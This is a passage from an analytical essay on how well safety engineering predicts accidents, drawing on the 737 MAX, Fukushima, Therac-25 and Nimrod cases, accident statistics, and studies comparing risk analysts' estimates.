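Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. In a normal accident, everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more small failures interact in a way nobody expected and make the whole system fail. Perrow thinks this is likely where a system is complex, so that its parts affect each other in unfamiliar ways, and tightly coupled, so that failures spread before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves were closed, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and another indicator misled the operators.

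The argument rests on the number of possible combinations. Suppose that a plant has a billion possible coincidences that could destroy it, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.63.

An analyst could correctly dismiss every hazard on the list as negligible and still be wrong about the risk of the plant as a whole. Real systems may have far fewer than a billion fatal combinations, and Perrow's theory does not give the number, but it explains why checking hazards one at a time can give false reassurance.

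Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, adds the "epistemic accident", which is caused by a belief that engineers had good reason to hold but that turned out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed inspectors would find fatigue cracks long before they grew that large.

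Boeing had tested this belief by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the intended life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had poorly bonded joints and flew in salt air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

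Downer argues that some accidents must result from mistaken beliefs, because even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain. His argument is convincing, but it does not show that such accidents are common. He grants that many accidents, perhaps most, have organisational causes. Even the Aloha accident is open to dispute, since the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme.

A normal accident is a coincidence that will probably never recur in the same form, so engineers learn little from it about valves or filters. They can learn more from an epistemic accident, which will recur in similar machines until someone corrects the mistaken belief that caused it. Downer thinks airliners became so reliable because manufacturers studied failures for decades and changed their designs slowly. His *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* adds that each tenfold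 improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate conditions ten times as rare, which makes a hidden mistake in their understanding more likely to matter. If he is right, a reliability estimate for a familiar design deserves much more trust than the same figure for a new one.

Neither theory accounts well for the three cases. Downer writes that the MAX crashes were rooted in avoidable design shortcomings. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow linked Fukushima to the normal accidents that are inevitable in complex systems. A year later he wrote that Fukushima was not a normal accident, because TEPCO "did not play safe". The data-entry error in the Therac-25 looks like a normal accident, but AECL could have protected patients without foreseeing the error.

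Fukushima comes closest to an epistemic accident if we consider when the judgment was made. In the 1960s, TEPCO's engineers had some reason to rely on the record of past earthquakes. That reliance became much harder to defend after the government's 2002 assessment, and harder still after the 2008 trial calculation. By the time the tsunami came, a partly excusable gap in knowledge had become an organisational failure.

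### The errors side by side

The table sorts the errors by type and shows who had pointed out each problem before the final accident in each case. "Inside" means within the company or, for the MAX, the FAA.

| Type of error | 737 MAX | Fukushima Daiichi | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard never listed | In part: the stabiliser movement was listed, but not together with the alerts from a failed sensor. Inside: a Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor | Yes: a great earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. Outside: government earthquake experts | Yes: programming errors. Outside: the Hamilton clinic's consultant asked for a sensor independent of the computer |
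| Severity underrated | Yes: "major". Inside: a test pilot judged a slow response catastrophic | In part: the force of the water and debris. Outside: IAEA guidance | In part: operators could continue after dose-rate faults. Outside: Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau |
| Probability invented | In part: a factor of 10⁻³ borrowed from flight-test guidance. No known warning | No: the design height did not depend on a probability | Yes: 10⁻¹¹ for a wrong energy, without justification. No known warning |
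| Contrary evidence discounted | Yes: the first crash. Inside: the FAA's forecast of about 15 more | Yes: the 2008 trial and the tsunami of 869. Inside: TEPCO's engineers. Outside: Okamura | Yes: burned patients. Outside: hospital physicists |
| Analysis not updated after a change | Yes: the greater authority of MCAS. No known warning | Yes: the height in the licence. No known warning | In part: old code reused without the old interlocks. No known warning |

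All three organisations were shown contrary evidence and discounted it. This supports the organisational explanation and agrees with the work of Barry Turner, a British sociologist who found in the 1970s that disasters usually followed a series of unheeded warnings. Downer replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because working systems constantly produce small irregularities. That objection is fair when the warning was a vague worry or a blown fuse, but it has less force here because several of the warnings identified the actual weak point: one sensor, one stretch of trench, one turntable.

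No one is known to have warned about the invented probabilities or outdated analyses. Outsiders could not easily notice these errors, because few people, even at the regulators, closely read the documents containing them. A physicist with an injured patient could see that something was wrong with the machine, but had no reason to know that AECL had written a probability of 10⁻¹¹ in a fault tree.

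### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft with a formal safety case. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to find this danger and that the people responsible for it had wasted that chance.

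BAE Systems prepared the safety case, a Ministry of Defence team managed the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found incompetence and complacency in all three. The analysts considered fire in the compartment concerned, but treated a fuel leak as improbable even though leaks were common across the fleet. They left many hazards open or unclassified. Nobody properly reopened the assessment after a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

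Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case then became paperwork to confirm what everyone believed. AECL had been similarly reassured by the Therac-25's early record. An organisation can produce every document the method requires without seriously looking for hazards.

This is mainly an organisational failure, but Leveson also sees a weakness in the format, because engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is dangerous. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who know the aircraft do more of the work. His proposals would make a careless case easier to spot, but reviewers would still have to be willing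 to look for one.

### Whose judgment failed?

An official finding combines what engineers believe with what their organisation is willing to accept. If managers suppress sound doubts, the finding can be badly wrong even if the engineers' private opinions are fairly reliable.

Suppose engineers notice 80% of dangerous designs and managers forward a quarter of their concerns to the official process. The process then catches 20% of dangerous designs. It would catch the same share if engineers noticed only 20% and managers forwarded every concern. These figures are invented, but they show why a record of bad findings cannot by itself discredit the engineers. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what people said before the decision.

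Downer (2013) gives examples of experts' doubts that did not reach the public. In the 1970s, US regulators commissioned WASH-1400, the study that established PRA for reactors. Brookhaven National Laboratory, their preferred contractor, thought the data too thin to predict probabilities, spoke of "charlatanism", and lost the work. In 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised its staff to avoid public statements such as "I cannot guarantee". Downer says that specialists still discuss the limits of their calculations among themselves, but seldom with the public or policymakers. An engineer speaking freely may therefore be a better guide than the agency's published number.

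But engineers also made and signed the findings. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated MCAS activation no worse than a single one. AECL's engineers told the physicist in Marietta that the suspected fault was impossible. A professional society of civil engineers wrote the tsunami method, and TEPCO said it had doubted the reliability of its own 2008 simulations. Engineers at BAE Systems worked on the Nimrod safety case. Nobody has shown that most of these people privately believed the opposite. Pressure from managers may have shaped what they were willing to see, but that would mean it affected their judgment, not just their reports.

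The evidence therefore supports only a partial defence of the individual engineer. It gives the most reason to distrust official findings, which failed in every case and concealed some of the doubts. It also gives reason to distrust the opinion of an engineer inside the organisation, especially when it repeats an assumption the whole profession shares. People with some independence, such as the Hamilton consultant and Okamura, did better, as did the Boeing engineer who asked about the sensor. But each of them had to identify only one weakness, while the official analysts had to decide whether an entire system was safe enough. Nobody knows how well the critics would have done at that.

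## How representative are these failures of certified systems?

The three cases cannot show how often certified systems fail, because people study them precisely because they failed. Three disasters among 1,000 approved systems would produce the same case studies as three among ten. Estimating a failure rate also requires counting the systems that went through a similar review and never hurt anyone. The critics in these cases are a selected group too, since few people remember warnings about failures that never happened.

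The absence of accidents also doesn't prove that a system's hazard analysis was sound. A mistake can do no harm for decades if nothing happens to expose it, as with the programming error in the Therac-20, so counting accidents gives only a minimum for how many systems were wrongly judged safe.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

People tend to think worse of a decision once they know it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured this by giving students descriptions of the same decisions with different outcomes. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but had an 8% chance of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when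 the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from his death.

Success raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points across all the matched cases. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their own ratings showed the bias. In another experiment, students judged gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so they had no reason to suspect that the decision maker had special knowledge. They rated a risky choice about 10 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when it turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

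Experts also judge the same decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave anaesthetists pairs of case histories that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Accident investigators also judge past decisions, and they always know the outcome.

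Hindsight bias, unlike outcome bias, makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Both biases could make Boeing, TEPCO and AECL look more careless than they were. They could also make Tohoku Electric look wiser, because a tsunami two metres higher would have flooded Onagawa, and its admired choice of site would now be seen as another failure. But neither bias changes what the documents show, since AECL's fault tree, for example, would have omitted programming errors even if no patient had been burned.

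Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be useful evidence when the person judging doesn't know what the decision maker knew. They remark that commissions of inquiry seldom examine decisions that turn out well. As a result, there is very little material on how many successful systems rested on equally doubtful assumptions.

### The record in aviation

Airliners rarely crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized how the MAX was certified, but it also gave a five-year world average of one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights and credited certification with "a major role" in that record. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The yearly count varies widely. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in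 2025.

To compare these figures with the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour behind aviation's severity classes, one has to convert flights into hours. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), large jets flew 78.3 million hours on 33.1 million flights in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. One fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is then roughly

1 ÷ (5,600,000 × 2.4) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

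The conversion is approximate because IATA also counts turboprops, which tend to make shorter flights. Still, the rate from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather, is slightly below the target for system failures alone, so the industry as a whole has achieved the level of safety its analysts promised.

Each flight total below is the number of losses divided by the published rate. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed, or damaged and never repaired.

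| Aircraft and period | Hull losses | Rate per million flights | Implied flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX to the end of 2018 | 1 | 4.90 | About 204,000 |
| 737 MAX after both crashes | 2 | 7.21 | About 277,000 |
| 737 MAX to the end of 2025 | 2 | 0.27 | About 7.4 million |
| 737 NG to the end of 2018 | 19 | 0.19 | About 100 million |

The first and last rows come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019), the second from AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* and the third from Boeing's 2026 edition. After two crashes, the MAX was losing aircraft at nearly 40 times the NG's rate. Only eight of the NG's 19 losses killed anyone on board, so the ratio for fatal losses is about 90. The Gazette reported a lower ratio, 14, because it compared the MAX with the whole 737 series, including the much less safe models of the 1960s.

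The two MAX crashes are a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation for them, even without the evidence about MCAS. If the MAX had been as safe as the NG, with 0.08 fatal losses per million flights, the expected number in 277,000 flights would have been 0.022, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 4,000. The MAX attracted attention because of its crashes, so the calculation should also allow for other aircraft types that could have started as badly. Boeing's 2019 table covers about 36 types. If 36 types all had the NG's loss rate, the chance that at least one would start this badly would still be under 1%.

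Flights are also the wrong unit for judging the analysts. Thirty-three million flights a year test the same few dozen designs over and over, and a hazard assessment that is right about a design stays right on every flight. A better question is how many designs contained a fatal misjudgment. Besides the MAX, at least four of the types in Boeing's table had crashes that investigators linked to a false assumption in the design:

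- The DC-10, whose cargo door could appear locked when it was not. One blew open near Paris in 1974 and 346 people died.
- The older 737s, whose rudder could jam or move the wrong way. Investigators connected this to crashes in 1991 and 1994.
- The 767, on which an engine's thrust reverser deployed in flight over Thailand in 1991. The certification work had treated this as controllable, after tests at low speed.
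- The early 747, one of which exploded off New York in 1996. Designers had relied on keeping every source of ignition out of the fuel tanks and had accepted that the vapour could burn.

That makes five of 36 types, or about one in seven, and a thorough search would probably find more. But if every design has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, as the International Federation of Airworthiness assumes, analysts made 3,600 judgments across the 36 types, and five errors are 0.14% of them. So aviation's analysts may be right about nearly every hazard they assess and still miss a deadly one in a substantial share of designs.

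Even the count of accidents depends on definitions. Boeing's 2026 edition leaves out Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board, because an international working group had classified its cause as unknown. Boeing's table therefore shows no hull losses for the 787.

### The record in nuclear power

Nuclear power has a much shorter record and has done worse against its own targets. Three accidents melted reactor cores at power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, which gives

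3 ÷ 14,500 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, counting accidents, or
5 ÷ 14,500 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, counting reactors.

Counting by reactor gives the average risk to a single reactor. Counting by accident is better for testing a prediction, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence.

The IAEA's safety advisers set a target of no more than 10⁻⁴ per year for severe core damage at existing plants and 10⁻⁵ at new ones. Published PRAs have often put the rate below the first target. WASH-1400, a US study from the 1970s, estimated about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A later US study of five plants, published in 1990, gave averages from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ for accidents that start inside the plant, a category that excludes tsunamis. The next table shows how well three of these rates would fit the record if they applied to every reactor.

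| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴, target for existing plants | 1.45 | 18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, WASH-1400 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁵, target for new plants | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is thus worse than the target for existing plants but does not clearly contradict it. The record is hard to reconcile with the WASH-1400 figure if that figure is read as a world average, but the study covered American designs, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States. Few of the reactors in the record were built to the target for new plants, so that target has hardly been tested.

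People disagree about which accidents to count. Defenders of nuclear power often exclude Chernobyl because its Soviet design had no Western equivalent, and the remaining two accidents would give a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. (The operating years of similar Soviet reactors should then be excluded too, which raises the rate a little.) Critics can add partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 in the United States in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, for a total of six accidents and a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Excluding a design after it has failed is the more questionable choice, because doing this after every accident will always give a rate close to zero.

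Old accidents also arguably deserve less weight, since operators made changes after each one. Including the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011, which had no core melts, would lower the accident rate to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. But chance creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years are compatible with a true rate from about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

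### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion hours

Even a large fleet would need centuries to log the billion hours behind aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit, and a billion hours without a failure would still not confirm it. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

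e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/t.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, often called the rule of three. To bring that bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. According to Boeing's 2026 report, all large Western-built jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, which is less than the required total and is spread across dozens of designs.

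By KNKT's estimate, the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours without an accident before the Lion Air crash. Under the same rule, the upper bound on the accident rate was 3 ÷ 500,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 6,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The MAX's clean record in September 2018 was therefore almost no evidence of whether MCAS was safe enough.

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that running several independently written programs side by side does not avoid the problem, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, which would take just as long to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that someone who has watched a system run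 for t hours without failure, and has no other information, should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours.

A simple design, a formal proof about part of the code or long experience with a similar product can also strengthen the claim, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A figure of 10⁻⁹ is therefore derived from a model and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about independence and completeness.

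### What made airliners safe?

If nobody can verify these figures in advance, the good record of airliners needs another explanation. Downer attributes it to the long study of failures in designs that change slowly, and to fleets large enough that manufacturers know from experience roughly how reliable an airliner will be. Reactors have provided far less experience to learn from. Large jets now spend about 9,000 aircraft-years in the air every year, so in less than two years they accumulate as much operating time as all power reactors had by 2011.

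The history of the accident rate supports him. In 1959 there were 40 fatal accidents per million flights, according to AviationPros' *Global Air Travel Last Year*, and Boeing's 2026 edition reports dramatic improvements over the next decade. The FAA did not publish the first edition of its guidance on system safety analysis until 1982, so the formal scheme of severity classes and probabilities cannot have caused that earlier decline. However, engineers already had methods for studying failures, and the first improvements may have been the easiest.

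Much of the accident record also depends on how airlines operate their aircraft. IATA's five-year average for jets is 5.37 accidents per million flights for airlines based in Africa and 0.14 for those in North Asia, a ratio of nearly 40. Fleets differ in age, and most of these accidents were not fatal. But airlines everywhere buy jets from the same few manufacturers, so differences in certification could hardly account for such a gap.

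Learning from crashes depends on investigation reports, but IATA found that investigators had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with international obligations, and only 19% in Africa. The lessons also come only after people have died, so learning from crashes is a poor substitute for preventing them.

The case for hazard analysis is that accident records don't show its successes. When an analyst finds that one broken pipe could disable every control on an aircraft, the designer adds another system and the accident doesn't happen. AECL's second analysis of the Therac-25 worked this way. A consultant could not be confident in the code for two dangerous functions, so AECL added hardware interlocks. On the older 737s, a failed angle-of-attack sensor set off false warnings but could not trigger MCAS. Boeing made the MAX much more dangerous by letting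 that sensor's readings trigger movement of the stabiliser without the detailed analysis that a higher severity class would have required.

New aircraft types don't settle the question, even though their analysts had to succeed before there was any service record. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the fall in accident rates to new technology in each generation of aircraft, along with continuous smaller improvements. AirlineRatings gives the first 737s 1.8 hull losses per million flights, the second generation 0.76 and the NG 0.18. But many of those technologies were responses to earlier crashes, so Downer would expect the same trend. The clean records of recent types are also limited evidence because they cover too few flights. The Airbus A380 has made more than a million flights without a hull loss, but for one million flights the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 3 per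 million, which is higher than the first 737s' rate.

Analysis and experience probably both contributed to the airliner safety record, since analysts learn from experience which failures to expect and apply those lessons to the next design. How much each contributed is unknown because there is no comparable fleet built without hazard analysis. But the record mostly reflects judgments that had already been corrected over decades of service, so it is much weaker evidence that a first judgment about an unfamiliar system will be right. Analysts of the 737 MAX, for example, misjudged the new part of an otherwise familiar aircraft.

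## How accurate is hazard analysis when it is tested?

Researchers can also test a hazard analyst's first judgment without waiting for accidents. They have asked several teams to analyse the same plant, and asked analysts to predict how often operators would make mistakes in a simulator. In these tests, analysts were good at naming the main hazards of a familiar plant but much worse at estimating how likely those hazards were.

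Some tests measure whether teams agree, and others measure whether their predictions match what happens. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct prediction, because teams that share data and assumptions can all make the same mistake. Every Japanese utility used the civil engineers' 2002 tsunami method, so a second team applying it at Fukushima Daiichi would probably have calculated a tsunami height close to TEPCO's. Disagreement is more informative, because if two teams' estimates for one event differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

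### Do different teams find the same hazards?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has organised several comparisons of risk analyses. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes an early one in which 11 teams each carried out a full risk analysis of an ammonia store. Most searched the process for possible failures with methods such as HAZOP and FMEA. Four teams instead listed every plausible break in a pipe or component that could release something flammable or toxic. The two approaches led to quite different results, and results also differed among teams that used the same approach.

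The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory repeated the exercise between 1998 and 2001 in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. Seven teams from six countries, including a regulator, a university and several research institutes, analysed another ammonia plant. It could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated liquid and another 1,000 tonnes under pressure, and it received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. The organisers took the teams to the site once, circulated answers to the teams' questions, and set some common assumptions.

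All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail. This is the most encouraging result in the tests, especially because the teams used different methods. But the main danger at an ammonia store, a toxic cloud from a broken tank, pipe or hose, is not hard to guess. The organisers also had no independent list of the plant's hazards, so the exercise could not reveal a hazard that all seven teams had missed.

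The teams also meant different things by "catastrophic event" and "likely event", and several redefined their categories for each project. Aviation avoids some of this confusion because the regulator defines the severity classes, though analysts can still disagree about which class a failure belongs in.

Teams agree less on a full list of hazards than on the most important ones. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared HAZOPs of two chemical processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Schmidt and Herbig, both consultants, conclude that HAZOPs are not objective, and that their value lies in the discipline they impose on a team and the record of its opinions.

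A simple model shows what this result could mean. Suppose that there are n sites and that each team recognises any given hazard with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them recognise it is pⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. These are equal when

(p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹ = n.

For three sites, the probability p that a team finds a given hazard is about 0.63, and for two to five sites it lies between 0.60 and 0.67. At 0.63, each team would miss about 37% of the hazards, and all three teams would miss the same 5% or so (0.37³).

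The model treats all hazards as equally easy to spot. If some are obvious and others obscure, the share that nobody finds will be higher than 5%. But the model may also underestimate how thorough the teams were, because nominally identical plants are seldom identical, and a hazard that only one site recorded may have existed only there. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that one competent team's list is complete.

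### How far apart are the numbers?

Six of the seven ASSURANCE teams estimated how often each accident in a common set would happen. The teams also estimated how far from the plant the ammonia concentration would reach 6,200 parts per million, which the project used as the threshold for the first deaths. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for seven of the accidents. An unloading arm is the jointed pipe that connects a truck or ship to the plant.

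| Accident | Estimated frequency per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Distance to first deaths in metres | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 200 to 680 | 3 |
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 80 to 3,466 | 43 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 118 to 2,300 | 19 |
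| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 320 to 2,200 | 7 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 250 to 4,755 | 19 |
| Main feed pipe leaks badly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 200 to 1,850 | 9 |
| One pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 570 to 3,800 | 7 |

One team expected the truck's unloading arm to fail about once in 270 years, and another expected it to fail about once in 7 million years. At least one estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 150. The project's closing summary gives somewhat different ranges, narrower for the pipes and wider for the truck's tank, but the estimates for the unloading arm still differ by a factor of 14,000.

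Many of the causes of this spread were mundane. For the main feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. Only some teams adjusted for the fraction of time a pipe was in use. Teams took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. They also disagreed about whether to include causes of failure such as excess pressure or external impact. A good reviewer could have corrected several of these differences, so the spread is wider than engineers' actual uncertainty about pipes. But a regulator usually receives only one analysis, and could not tell from its final number that another team would have counted 100 times as much pipe.

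The six teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood than on their frequencies. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the teams were nearly unanimous about the most likely accidents and fully agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. This suggests that hazard analysis can be a reasonable guide to which problem to fix first even when its frequency estimates are poor.

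Rankings can fail too, as the seventh team's did. The team ranked accidents by how many independent faults had to coincide to cause them, without estimating how likely each fault was. It therefore placed the rupture of a truck's tank, which needed only one or two faults, among the most likely accidents, and the failure of the ship's unloading arm, which needed four, among the least likely. Most of the other teams ranked the arm's failure at or near the top. The number of safeguards is a poor guide to an accident's likelihood unless someone also judges how good each safeguard is.

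For most of the accidents, the teams disagreed more about frequency than about severity. Their distance estimates varied most for a spill of refrigerated ammonia from a ship's tank onto water, ranging from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. This was partly because the teams differed on how much ammonia would dissolve and how much would evaporate. Researchers had not yet agreed on how to model such a spill.

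Scientists can test estimates of severity by releasing a gas and measuring the cloud. Slides from HSE (2022), Britain's workplace safety regulator, compare many dispersion models from Europe and North America with measurements from ammonia releases. For one family of models, some predictions agreed well with the data, but outliers widened the overall spread in concentration to a factor of between 10 and 100. Most models tended to predict too little gas far from the source when compared with at least one set of measurements. Scientists can therefore use experiments to identify and correct a wrong dispersion model, but they can seldom do the same for an estimate that a tank will rupture once in a million years.

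### Do the differences change a decision?

Planners use such results to decide how close to a plant people may live. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's analysis would have put the edge of the lethal zone at 570 metres and another's at 3,800 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that variation between analysts can affect planning more than the choice between planning methods.

Large errors matter less when a plant's risk is far from the acceptable limit. All the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found it unacceptable. But the organisers had invented a dense population close to the plant so that differences would show up, and one team found that the risk only modestly exceeded the limit. The limit for an accident that kills N people or more was 10⁻³ ÷ N² per year. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, this allows 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged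 from 20 to 2,000.

For 20 deaths the limit is 10⁻³ ÷ 20² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so the most optimistic team's estimated frequency was four times the limit. For 2,000 deaths the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, and the most pessimistic team's estimated frequency was 40,000 times the limit. If every team's frequencies had been five times lower, this part of the most optimistic team's results would have been acceptable, while the most pessimistic team's frequency would still have been 8,000 times the limit. The pessimistic team was an outlier, but even without it the estimates ranged from 20 to 200 deaths.

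### Can analysts predict what operators will do?

None of the chemical-plant comparisons checked the teams' results against real events. Researchers have come closer to doing this with human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs such estimates wherever an operator has to notice a problem or start a pump. Some human errors, unlike tank ruptures, happen often enough for researchers to count.

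Early comparisons again measured only agreement. Boring and colleagues describe one in which 15 teams studied work on the feedwater systems of a German nuclear plant. The organisers removed the sources of disagreement one at a time:

1. Each team first analysed routine test procedures in its own way. The teams divided the work into such different steps that nobody could compare the results.
2. The organisers then specified two errors for everyone to analyse and told the teams which two methods to use. The probabilities still varied widely.
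3. Finally, the organisers defined a single error precisely and asked only for its probability. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained, because analysts looked up different entries in the same handbook of error rates.

Kirwan obtained the best results, using simpler tasks. He took 30 tasks from a database of human errors, all but one with an error rate observed in a plant or simulator. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each of three methods, estimated the rates without knowing them. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate, and 23 of the 30 analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates. The analysts showed real predictive skill, but a factor of 10 is a generous margin and the tasks were mostly routine maintenance. Kirwan left out tasks in which an operator has to work out what is wrong.

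An experiment by Zimolong shows that an analysis can predict the average error rate well and still misjudge what causes the errors. In the experiment, 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions and made an error 2.9% of the time. One method predicted 3.7% and another predicted 1.6% to 2.4%, both close to the actual rate. But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking matched the real one only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information to process mattered more. The judges were not experts, so the result is better evidence about intuition than about the judgment of trained analysts.

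### Fourteen crews in a simulator

The most thorough test used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), summarises the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated emergencies without knowing in advance what would happen, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The experts who reviewed the predictions did not see the crews' results until they had finished their review, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions.

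Each emergency had a standard and a difficult version. In one emergency, a tube broke in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine, and the crew had to find and isolate the leaking generator. In the difficult version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that would have indicated the leak failed. Seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

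In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. Once the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, the crew had to start cooling the reactor directly by pumping in water and opening relief valves. In the difficult version, two of the three level gauges stuck just above 12%, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never start this cooling. Some crews watched the levels but did not notice anything odd because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply.

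*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) compares the teams' numbers with the crews' results. Even with the highest and lowest predictions for each task removed, the probabilities differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the broken tube and about 10 for the lost water supply. Taken together, the predictions correctly identified the hardest tasks. But individual teams often ranked the tasks in the wrong order, and some gave almost the same probability to tasks that nobody failed and tasks that most crews failed.

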